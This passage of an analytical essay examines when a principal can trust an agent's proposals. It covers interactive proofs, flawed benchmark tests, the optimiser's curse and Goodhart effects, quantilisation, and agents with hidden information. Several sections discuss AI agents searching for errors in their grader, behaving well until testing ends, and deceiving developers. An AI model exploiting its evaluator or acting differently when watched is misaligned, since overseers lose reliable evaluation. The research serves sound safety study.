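1. The principal asks for the sum over *y* alone, with *x* left as a variable. The true answer is 4x + 2, but this gives 2 and 6, which add up to 8. To defend its claim, the agent has to send something else, such as 5x + 2, which gives 2 and 7.
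2. She picks a random number for *x*, say 10. The agent's formula gives 52, so it now has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 52. The true figure is 42.
3. She asks for g(10, y) with *y* left as a variable. The true answer is 20y + 11. The agent sends 30y + 11, because this gives 11 and 41, which add up to 52.
4. She picks a random number for *y*, say 7. The agent's formula gives 221. She works out g(10, 7) for herself, gets 151, and rejects the claim.

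Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the agent's false formula passes a round only if she picks the crossing point. If she picks from a million numbers, the agent's chance of success is at most two in a million. Each round removes one variable, so a sum over 40 invoices takes 40 rounds instead of a trillion additions. The formulas are then curves that can cross more often, so she picks from a larger range.

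Adi Shamir used this technique to prove that interactive proofs exist for every question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. But an honest prover might need that time too. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum removed this obstacle for a large class of ordinary computations in *Delegating Computation* (2008). They arrange the computation in layers of simple additions and multiplications, with the input at the bottom and the result at the top. The agent states the result, and the sum-check protocol converts this claim into a claim about the layer below, and so on down until only a claim about the input is left. The principal has the input, so she can check that claim herself. The agent does only moderately more work than the computation requires, and the principal does little more than read the input.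 She saves less work when there are more layers, and if every step has to wait for the one before, there are too many layers for the check to be quick.

All these methods establish that the agent solved the problem it was given. If the principal asked for the wrong computation, the result is useless to her even though the proof is convincing.

### Where the advantage disappears

An agent often claims that its proposal is the best available, which is usually much harder to check than whether the proposal is good. A delivery company can confirm that a route is shorter than 500 kilometres by adding up its legs, but nobody knows a form of short proof that could show, in every case where it is true, that no shorter route exists. For some other problems, the best solution comes with a proof that is easy to check. If an agent finds a way to send the maximum flow through a network of pipes, say 50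 litres of water a second, it can prove that no plan sends more by identifying a set of pipes that all the water has to cross and whose combined capacity is 50 litres a second. A principal who wants only to improve on her own best option can ignore claims that a proposal is the best available, but she needs them to decide whether a longer search would be worthwhile.

Other options can't be evaluated before the decision has to be made. A fund manager might beat the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, with annual results that typically vary by 10 points either way. After *n* years, the uncertainty in his average is about 10/√n points. It takes 100 years for his advantage to be twice that uncertainty, which is the usual minimum for ruling out luck. Even clients who can see his full record therefore have to decide whether to hire him without knowing how good he is.

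A goal may also have no precise test. If none of the bookkeeper's 40 invoices is for more than £10,000, their combined total is at most 40 million pence. The invoices can form 1.1 trillion sets, so an average of more than 27,000 sets share each possible total. The agent's set may therefore add up to the right total without being the invoices the customer meant to pay. To check that, the bookkeeper would have to ask the customer.

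Finally, the principal can miss a fault because she doesn't know such a fault is possible. The family viewing a house might check the roof and the boiler and never think to ask about an old mine shaft under the garden. They would feel as sure about the house as if they had checked everything.

### What a shopper can verify

How common these cases are now matters in AI research, because some researchers hope that AI systems will work out how to make later systems safe while people evaluate the results. Jan Leike, who then led this kind of research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. His examples included sport, consumer products, most jobs, academic research and problems in NP. Almost anyone can compare two smartphones, for instance, though very few people could build one.

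John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) also considers consumer products and comes to the opposite conclusion. Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, wrote the essay to explain why he disagrees with Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. His best guess is that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy, so that delegation works in some deep and general sense. Wentworth thinks that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find faults he would have paid to fix. He didn't notice them when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. For example, his desk and screen leave his neck at a slightly awkward angle, but he feels sore hours later and has to think to work out why.

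His other examples come from work:

- A hundred people each make one part of an expensive product, and it fails. Finding out who made the mistake would be a large project in itself, so even afterwards a worker may not know whether he did his job correctly.
- A research paper reports the role of a certain protein in the body's response to surgery. A reader can look for signs of incompetent fraud, but can't tell from the paper alone whether the finding is true.
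- A contractor delivers part of an app. Software exists that can prove code meets a specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the code.

Several readers replied that this misses the point. They can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak and that a pepper grinder grinds pepper, though they couldn't make either. One commenter, who claimed to partly share Christiano's view, distinguished "verification is easy" from "verification is easier than generation" and defended only the second. Hidden faults in a fridge count against the second claim only if building a better fridge would be easier than finding the faults. Another commenter denied that Christiano thinks verification is generally easy, pointing out that he considers it hard to tell whether a job candidate is any good. Christiano did not reply, so Wentworth's account of his position is best treated as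 a guess.

The readers are right about premise 2 as it stands. Wentworth is better off with his imperfect fridge than he would be building his own, and judging a fridge is easier than building one. His examples are more damaging to premise 3, which requires the evaluation to be reliable. An undetected fault in a fridge loses him a little money or comfort, but other faults can make a proposal worse than having no proposal. Suppose that hiring the contractor saves £20,000, and that code which passes every check still has a 2 per cent chance of containing a security hole that would cost £2 million. The expected loss is £40,000, twice the saving. The principal should have turned the code down, even though checking it may have been far easier than writing it.

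When pressed, Wentworth defended a narrower claim, that if people's survival depends on an AI system having even one property that is hard to verify, they can't safely leave making it safe to other AI systems. One of his candidates for such a property is that the system isn't deceiving its developers. A commenter answered that deception takes many forms, that developers can detect some of them, and that they could learn from the simple forms how likely their methods are to produce the others. This is reasonable if the hidden forms have the same causes as the visible ones, but it helps much less if the system is good at hiding the most harmful forms.

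The theory of NP doesn't help either side much. One commenter pointed out that for a hard mathematical problem, we can write down a method that would solve it given enough time. Nobody can write down such a method for "find the fridge that is best for me in the long run", so the shopper lacks a definition of success, which a faster computer wouldn't provide. This also weakens Leike's argument, since we can learn little from subset sum about how hard it is to judge research.

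Evaluating work can be harder than doing it oneself. A programmer writing her own code can stick to techniques she understands, but when she reviews a colleague's code, she has to understand whatever techniques he used. Another participant in the discussion found that whether reviewing is easier depends on the size of the task. He would rather write the next few lines of a program himself than have a colleague write them, but he can review a whole feature much faster than he could build it. However, he can't tell whether it was the right feature to build unless he knows the plan for the entire project.

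### Measuring the gap in language models

Researchers can use language models to measure the difference between generating and verifying, because a model can attempt the same question many times. Suppose a model gets a question right on one try in five. Ten independent tries will include at least one correct answer 89 per cent of the time, but someone who picks one of the ten at random will be right only 20 per cent of the time. How much better than 20 per cent she can do depends on how well she evaluates the answers.

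Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tested this on mathematics and other reasoning questions. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, wrote many answers to each question. A group of models no larger than Llama scored the answers, and the researchers gave more weight to the scorers that seemed more accurate. The selected answers were correct 87.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 86.7 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini, which had received much more training in reasoning. Better evaluation alone made up for a considerable difference in ability on these questions, which have a single correct answer.

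A model can also judge its own work. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy rises when models write several answers, score them, and keep the ones they scored highest. Models trained with more computing power gained more, relative to their room for improvement. On factual questions there was almost no gain, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is a simple procedure, but it helps only if the evaluator can carry it out, and on small puzzles only the largest models gained much.

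Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are harder to judge than short answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) asked experts, and then two models, to grade model-written solutions to the six problems of that year's US Mathematical Olympiad. The grading models gave credit for unjustified reasoning and inflated some scores by a factor of up to 20. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so that figure is out of date.

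The difficulty persists in research. In February 2026 OpenAI tried one of its models on First Proof, a set of ten research problems chosen by leading mathematicians. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought after hearing from experts that at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, but it had also been confident about a sixth that turned out to be wrong.

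### Machine-checked and unchecked proofs

Mathematicians can avoid much of this labour by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that anyone can then trust the proof as long as the statement of the problem was translated into Lean correctly. A Lean proof is close to an ideal certificate because, although it may take enormous effort to find, a computer can check it without anyone needing to understand why it works.

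Some of the mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are easier to check than others. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes that only about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, which a computer can check. Mathematicians have to read the arguments for the rest.

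One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about those without a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports his view and that of Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Premise 2 may still hold for each manuscript, since reading a proof is usually easier than discovering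 it. But when an agent can produce hundreds of proofs in the time an expert needs to read one, how much the principal can evaluate limits what she can gain from the agent's search.

A Lean proof settles only whether the formal statement follows from the axioms. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper to understand the solution could therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

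Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. OpenAI's earlier paper, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included a Lean proof of every result. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices. Experts then went through the nearly 250-page paper and told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

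### Tests that reject correct work

Software tests seem to offer programmers similar certainty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real projects. An AI model receives a description of a fault and the existing code, and writes a fix without seeing the tests. The model succeeds if the fixed program passes all of them. OpenAI put together the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and discarding those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

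OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many faulty tests had gone undetected in the benchmark. It describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they found. The reviewers judged 59.4 per cent of the tasks to be seriously flawed. In 35.5 per cent of all the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and a further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

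One task asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description, so a good solution failed if it used any other name. Another task described one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

The audit covered tasks that a strong model had found difficult, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole set. That share is still 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the 500. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and many of the tasks still unsolved may have been impossible to solve by fair means. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labelled "Flawed".

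An evaluation that wrongly rejects good proposals wastes the agent's work, but it never leaves the principal with less than her own best option. The flawed tests did more harm than this because OpenAI was using them to compare models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it. The model had evidently been trained on material about the real fix. On tasks like this, a model that remembered the original solution could pass where one that wrote an equally good fix of its own would fail.

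## How a strong search exploits errors in the evaluation

The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified mostly rejected good work. An evaluation that overrates some options causes a different problem, because searching for the highest rating tends to find the most overrated options. Even if the agent is completely obedient, this threatens premise 3, that the principal's evaluation stays reliable however hard the agent searches. Suppose for now that the agent knows nothing the principal doesn't, and returns whichever option she rates highest.

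### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the options' true values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Her rating of an option is its true value plus an error. The errors have the same distribution and are independent of the true values, so she has no tendency to rate any given option too high or too low.

The ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of ten ratings averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the ratings, so on average half of any rating is error. The option she picks is therefore worth only 1.09 on average.

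| Options searched | Average rating of the top option | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve. Suppose only that her rating of each option is right on average, and call the true value of the best option *m*. Her rating of that option averages *m*, and the top rating is at least as high, so the top rating averages at least *m*. The option she picks is worth at most *m*. On average, then, the rating of her pick is at least its true value, and it is higher whenever errors sometimes affect which option comes top.

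The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, because then only the errors determine which one gets the top rating. If three options are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the top rating averages 0.85, which is entirely error. With 30 such options it averages about 2. If the three true values are one unit apart, she picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and overestimates her pick by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for this average overestimate, but *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced that figure to a mistake in the simulation.

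*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the paper, stresses that the curse is an error in the estimate and doesn't necessarily make the decision a bad one. The table supports this, since searching 1,000 options instead of ten doubles her disappointment but also doubles what she gets.

She can still lose when she compares the winner with an option of her own. Suppose she already has an option she knows is worth 1.5. If she accepts the best of ten whenever its rating is above 1.5, she averages 1.29, which is less than she would have had without searching. She should accept it only if its rating is above 3, because an option rated 3 is worth 1.5 on average. She then seldom accepts anything, but her average rises to 1.54.

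### Correcting the ratings

To find the right bar, she halved the rating. Smith and Winkler recommend a general version of this correction, which uses Bayes' rule to combine each rating with what she believed about the options beforehand. If the true values average 0 with variance *v* (the square of their standard deviation), and the errors are normal with variance *e*, her corrected estimate is

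rating × v / (v + e)

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the average. The corrected estimate is the posterior mean, the average true value of an option given all her ratings. It already accounts for those ratings, and she uses nothing else to pick the option with the highest corrected estimate. So if her model of the values and errors is right, her pick will on average be worth what she expects, whether she searched ten options or a million.

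Shrinkage changes what she expects, but it can change which option she picks only if some ratings are more reliable than others. A reader's comment beneath *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box has an accurate label that reads 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to about 20 coins either way, and the highest reads 60. Those nine boxes all hold 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the highest label ends up with 45 instead of 50. The nine labels average 48.6, and label errors of up to about 20 coins could explain all the variation between them. A careful chooser would therefore expect about 48.6 coins in each of the nine and take the box marked 50.

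Other readers objected that it isn't obvious which prior beliefs to start from, and this matters more as the search widens. Suppose the principal thinks her errors have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. She halves her ratings when she should divide them by five. She then expects 1.72 from the best of ten but gets 0.69, and expects 3.62 from the best of 1,000 but gets 1.45. The wider search still helps her, but the overestimate that remains after her correction roughly doubles.

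A simple safeguard is to rate the winning option again from scratch. If the second rating's errors are independent of the first's, the second rating will on average equal the option's true value, because it wasn't used to choose the option. Rating again doesn't help if both ratings share the same mistakes.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how misleading shared mistakes can be. They found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used data to choose a policy, such as a rule for setting prices, and reported how much it would improve results. In 53 of them, the researchers estimated the improvement with the same kind of statistical model that had selected the policy, and 35 of these used exactly the same model. Bastani and colleagues then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, with data constructed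 so that no policy could raise employment above what random assignment achieved. The usual method still produced estimated gains of about 60 per cent. They also prove that such false gains can survive even if researchers choose the policy with one half of the data and evaluate it with the other, because two models of the same type can have the same bias. Matching refugees to cities by computer may still work. One of the teams that developed such a system has begun to test it with a method that doesn't rely on a model's predictions, and reports promising early results.

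### When harder selection stops working

A wider search helped in the first table because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. It doesn't help in the following example. Suppose half the options are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth −1. The principal's errors are equally likely to be upward or downward, and the chance that an error's size exceeds *x* is 1/x², for any *x* above 1. She sets a minimum rating and picks at random from the options that meet it.

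| Minimum rating | Options that meet it | Share of these that are good | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.005% | 51% | 0.02 |

To reach a rating of 100, a good option needs an error of at least 99 and a bad one an error of at least 101. These errors are almost equally likely, so a rating of 100 is almost no evidence of quality, and an option chosen this way is barely better than one chosen at random. If the errors were normally distributed, an error of 101 would be so much rarer than one of 99 that practically every option with such a rating would be good.

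Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As the minimum rating rises without limit, the expected true value of the options that meet it returns to the average of all options if four conditions hold. The errors must be independent of the true values, and the true values must have a finite average. The errors must also be heavy-tailed, roughly meaning that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Huge true values must be much rarer than huge errors. If the errors are still independent but have tails as thin as the bell curve's, the expected true value instead grows without limit, provided that the true values have no upper limit.

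Independence is essential to the good result too. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values follow a standard normal distribution, options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. Her rating of every option is right on average, and no error is heavy-tailed. Yet an option with a rating of 10 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error. As she raises the minimum, the average true value of what she accepts approaches 1 and then stops improving. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, since options worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to pass.)

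A principal who knew how her errors behaved could still use her ratings. In the example with good and bad options, she would prefer an option rated just above 2 to one rated 100. Shrinkage here reverses the order of some options. The harm comes from assuming that a higher rating is always better.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs trained to predict how people would judge a piece of text, and found little sign of them. They suspect that when harder selection makes real results worse, it is usually because errors and true values are related.

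Yu, Wu and Block measured a decline of this kind in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model selected the one it scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the share of correct selections on school mathematics problems rose to 79.3 per cent, then fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 answers. On a set of varied reasoning problems, it fell from a peak of 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

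Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by lowering the scores of unusual answers. They trained a second program to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual and its score unreliable. With this penalty, accuracy on the mathematics problems was 81.1 per cent when the search chose among 512 answers. On the reasoning problems, accuracy was 22.1 per cent using the penalty alone and 11.0 per cent using the penalty and the reward model's score together, so the score made selection worse there, at least when the search was that wide.

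### An agent that aims at the rating

In the cases discussed so far, the largest errors came up by chance. An agent that wants a high rating and understands how the principal rates options can look directly for errors in her ratings. *Embedded Agency* calls this the adversarial form of Goodhart's law and warns that it is hard to observe in trials, since an adversary has a reason to behave well until testing is over.

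Some AI safety researchers conclude that nobody should build an agent whose only aim is a favourable verdict from a grader. The grader might be a person, a program, or a formula that calculates the expected utility of each plan. Their argument runs as follows:

1. When plans can be long and varied, some of them will get a high verdict for reasons that have nothing to do with the goal.
2. An agent that cares only about the verdict has no reason to prefer an honest plan to one of these.
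3. An honest plan can score only as highly as its real results justify, while a misleading plan has no such limit. As the agent searches more widely, it becomes more likely to settle on a misleading plan.

Two schoolboys illustrate the problem. One wants to work hard, and the other wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. They behave alike while they are young. But the mother is attracted to the gym teacher, and without realising it she thinks better of any plan that involves him. The second boy eventually notices this and spends less time on his work and more near the gym. If he became far more intelligent than his mother, he could look for an argument that would make her approve of anything. The first boy would have no use for such an argument, because he was never aiming for her approval.

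On this view, a simpler goal doesn't solve the problem. If the agent's task is to make diamonds, it will search for whatever the grader mistakes for diamonds. Evaluating is usually easier than searching, but this doesn't help much, because the comparison assumes nobody designed the option to defeat the evaluation.

The first step of the argument fails for some tasks. An agent cannot find a weakness in Freivalds' test of a matrix product by searching, as long as the principal tosses her coins after she receives the table. The argument is also weak for narrow searches. Someone who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may pick the wrong one, but she is unlikely to come across a plan that exploits her judgement with disastrous results. The argument is strongest for open-ended goals and very wide searches, where the principal has most to gain from delegating. The researchers who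 make it would prefer an agent that wants the result itself, like the first boy, but this leaves the problem of how to give an agent that aim.

### Evaluating the procedure

If the principal accepts that a wide search will find plans that mislead her, she can evaluate "take whatever I rate highest" as an option in its own right, and she should rate it poorly. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, accepting only options she rates at least 100 is worth 0.02 to her, while accepting anything she rates at least 2 is worth 0.80. She can work this out from how often large errors occur, without knowing which options she overrates.

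She therefore has to evaluate the procedure that produced a proposal as well as the proposal itself, and she should evaluate the procedure before she sees the proposal. Once she has seen a proposal that misleads her, she will think it excellent and may decide that her rule against such proposals doesn't apply to it.

She has no list of true values to compare her ratings with, but she can judge them in hindsight. People regret investments that looked safe and dislike coffee that a friend had convinced them they would enjoy. She can compare how good her choices looked beforehand with how good they seem now, and look for patterns in her mistakes. But this record covers only the kinds of option she has already tried. A much stronger search may find unfamiliar kinds, where her errors could be far larger, so her estimate of the procedure is least reliable for the most powerful agents.

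### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed a procedure for someone who expects some options to be harmful in ways the ratings miss but can't tell which. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as quantilisation:

1. Choose a baseline, meaning a probability distribution over options that is reasonably safe to draw from at random. It might reflect how likely a competent person would be to choose each option.
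2. Rank the options by rating.
3. Pick at random from the top fraction *q* of the baseline, keeping the options' relative probabilities.

If *q* is 0.1, the procedure picks from the top tenth. No option is then more than ten times as likely as it was under the baseline. In general, if D(a) is the baseline probability of option *a* and Q(a) its probability under quantilisation,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Expected harm therefore can't exceed 1/q times the baseline's expected harm. This holds even if the most harmful options have the highest ratings.

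We can see what the principal gives up by returning to the normal values and errors, with 1,000 equally likely options. Suppose the option she rates highest has a hidden fault that her rating doesn't reflect.

| Procedure | Average with no fault | Chance of picking the fault | Average if it costs 10 | Average if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random from all 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% | −0.01 | −0.10 |
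| Pick at random from the top 10% | 1.24 | 1% | 1.14 | 0.24 |
| Pick at random from the top 1% | 1.88 | 10% | 0.88 | −8.12 |
| Take the highest rating | 2.29 | 100% | −7.71 | −97.71 |

If no option has a fault, picking from the top 10 per cent gives her 1.05 less than she could have had, a loss of nearly half. But she is still better off overall when the fault causes a loss of 100. The right *q* depends on how much harm the baseline would do, and *Embedded Agency* points out that she may have no good way to estimate this.

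Taylor also proved that no other procedure offers a better guarantee when hidden effects can only be harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines other assumptions. If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit doesn't, either drawing from the baseline or choosing the highest-rated action gives the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only drawing from the baseline gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests that this case fits fully general tasks, because ordinary actions can have large and complicated consequences.

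Carey tested quantilisation in three simulated tasks where AI systems were given a misleading score to pursue. In one, a pinball game, they could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisation did better by the intended standard than maximising the score in all three tasks. It did much better than imitating human players in only one task, and only when it picked from the top 1 per cent. It did slightly worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

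Yu and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that keep selection close to typical answers. These methods restrict all unusual options equally, even those that are unusual because they are better. If nobody like the principal would have thought of the best option, she therefore gains least from a human baseline, though she most needs a more capable agent. If she lets the agent supply the baseline instead, it can fill the list with harmful options, and a guarantee of at most ten times the baseline's harm then gives her little protection.

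The guarantee also weakens when she uses the procedure repeatedly. With *q* at 0.1, a single harmful act becomes at most ten times as likely as under the baseline, but a particular sequence of three acts can become 1,000 times as likely. If only the whole sequence is harmful, as when three trades that look innocent together crash a market, she would have to apply the procedure to complete plans rather than to each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions and shows that, for a standard class of problems, the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

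## When the agent knows something the principal does not

So far the principal's mistakes have been her own, and the agent has known nothing that she didn't. But she usually hires an agent because it knows more than she does, so its proposals may depend on things she can't see. Premise 4 excludes this by requiring that she learns nothing about an option's value from the agent's proposing it, beyond what she can see for herself.

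### The same house, found or proposed

Suppose a buyer is choosing a house on a large new estate where all the houses look alike. Nine in ten are sound, and a sound house is worth +10 to her, compared with buying nothing. The tenth stands over an old mine shaft and will start to crack after a few years, which makes it worth −50. She can't tell which houses are which, so she rates every one of them at

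0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4

This evaluation is correct. If she picks a house herself, she will get 4 on average, and she can't improve on that by looking harder.

An estate agent has the old mining maps, which show which houses stand over a shaft, and there are always both sound and unsound houses for sale. If he wants to help a buyer, he offers her a sound house, worth +10. If he doesn't care which house she buys, he offers one at random, and it is worth +4 on average even though he has the maps. If he is opposed to her, perhaps because the developer pays him to get rid of the bad houses, he offers one over a shaft, worth −50. The houses look the same to her, so she rates whichever one he offers at +4.

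Her rating is E[u(*o*)], the expected value of option *o*. What she needs is

E[u(*o*) | the agent proposed *o*]

which is the expected value of *o* once she takes into account that this agent chose to propose it. The difference between the two figures is the selection effect. It is +6 for the helpful agent, 0 for the indifferent one and −54 for the opposed one.

By the argument for delegating a search, she should accept any proposal she rates above her own best option. Suppose the house the opposed agent offers also has a better kitchen, worth 1 to her. She rates it at 5 and her own pick at 4, so she accepts and ends up with −49. She correctly judged everything she could see, and the agent only made a proposal. A higher bar protected her from a spiteful agent when she could see what each option was worth. It doesn't help here because a flawed house can pass any bar that a sound one can.

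The argument is valid again if the principal compares her own option with the second figure instead of the first. But then she has to estimate how the agent chooses, and she kept the evaluation for herself to avoid doing that.

### How far she has to trust the agent

Let *p* be the probability she gives to the agent's being opposed, and suppose she is sure that he is helpful otherwise. Accepting his proposal is then worth

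10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p

Accepting his proposal is better than her own pick, which is worth 4, only if *p* is below 0.10, and better than buying nothing only if *p* is below one sixth. If she thinks that an agent who isn't opposed to her is indifferent, accepting is worth 4 − 54*p*, so she should never prefer his proposal to her own pick.

She need not assume that the agent is one of these extreme types. Suppose the agent is *r* times as likely to propose any given flawed house as any given sound one. The odds that a house on the estate is flawed are one to nine, so by Bayes' rule the odds that a proposed house is flawed are *r* to nine.

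| How many times as likely he is to propose a flawed house (*r*) | Chance that a proposed house is flawed | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +10.0 |
| 0.5 | 5% | +6.8 |
| 1 | 10% | +4.0 |
| 1.8 | 17% | 0.0 |
| 5 | 36% | −11.4 |
| 20 | 69% | −31.4 |

An agent can remove all the value of buying even if he favours flawed houses by less than two to one. He might favour them simply because they are easier to get.

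The harm an opposed agent can do also depends on how many options he has. Suppose he can offer only the houses on his own list, a random sample from the estate.

| Houses on his list | Average if he is helpful | Average if he is opposed | She should accept only if the chance that he is opposed is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | (makes no difference) |
| 2 | 9.4 | −1.4 | 50% |
| 5 | 10.0 | −14.6 | 24% |
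| 10 | 10.0 | −29.1 | 15% |
| 50 | 10.0 | −49.7 | 10% |

With one house on the list, the agent has nothing to select from, so his maps and motives make no difference. Flaws are rare on the estate, so a helpful agent with two houses can almost always offer a sound one, and adding more houses helps him little. An opposed agent keeps benefiting from a longer list until it almost certainly includes a flawed house. So the longer the list, the more confident the buyer has to be that the agent is on her side before she delegates to him. If sound houses were rare instead, a longer list would be more useful to the helpful agent.

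An opposed agent without the maps is also harmless, since he can only offer a house at random. If she were certain that he was opposed and had the maps, his proposal would help her a little. On an estate with 100 houses, ten of them flawed, she could cross off the one he proposed and pick from the other 99, which raises her average from 4 to about 4.5. This works only once, because an agent who expected this would start proposing sound houses.

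The principal has the most difficulty when she can't tell whether the agent is aligned with her. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models this situation with an AI agent that is either perfectly aligned with the principal or prefers a different action from hers. She can't punish the agent or restrict what it can do, but she can test it on tasks that resemble the real one and use the results to decide whether to use it. If an opposed agent can recognise the tests, she learns little from them about how likely the agent is to be aligned.

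### An agent with no wish to harm her

The table for *r* applies to an agent's behaviour, whatever his reasons. Suppose the builders avoided the unsafe ground around each shaft, so that 80 per cent of the flawed houses have large gardens, compared with 20 per cent of the sound ones. The buyer values a large garden at 1 and does not know that large gardens are linked to mine shafts.

A second estate agent does not want to harm her. He is paid according to how highly she rates the house he shows her, and he has learnt from earlier buyers that people like large gardens, so he always shows her a house with one. A flawed house is four times as likely as a sound one to have a large garden, so 31 per cent of the houses he might show her are flawed. She rates the house he shows her at 5, but on average it is worth −7.5. If every flawed house had a large garden and no sound house did, he would harm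 her as much as the opposed agent does.

Giving him the mining maps wouldn't help, because a sound house with a small garden would still earn him less. If he cares only about his pay, he will keep showing her large gardens. She wouldn't learn much by investigating his motives either. She could conclude, correctly, that he had nothing against her, set *p* at zero, and still lose by accepting.

Paying an agent according to the principal's rating harms her when the features she likes tend to come with flaws she can't see. The second agent knows her taste, so he chooses options she will rate highly, and those are more likely to have the hidden flaws. This can happen even if he knows no more about the shafts than she does.

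### Lemons, auctions and swaps

Economists have studied the same effect in markets, where the seller's willingness to sell takes the place of the agent's proposal. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considered used cars, whose owners know their quality better than buyers do. Suppose the cars are worth between £0 and £10,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. If she offers £6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car she could get is worth £3,000 to its owner and £4,500 to her, so she expects to lose £1,500. If she lowers her offer to £4,000, the owners of the better cars no longer sell, and she expects to lose £1,000. At every price up to £10,000, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of what she pays. She therefore buys nothing, although any of these cars could have been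 sold at a price that benefited both sides.

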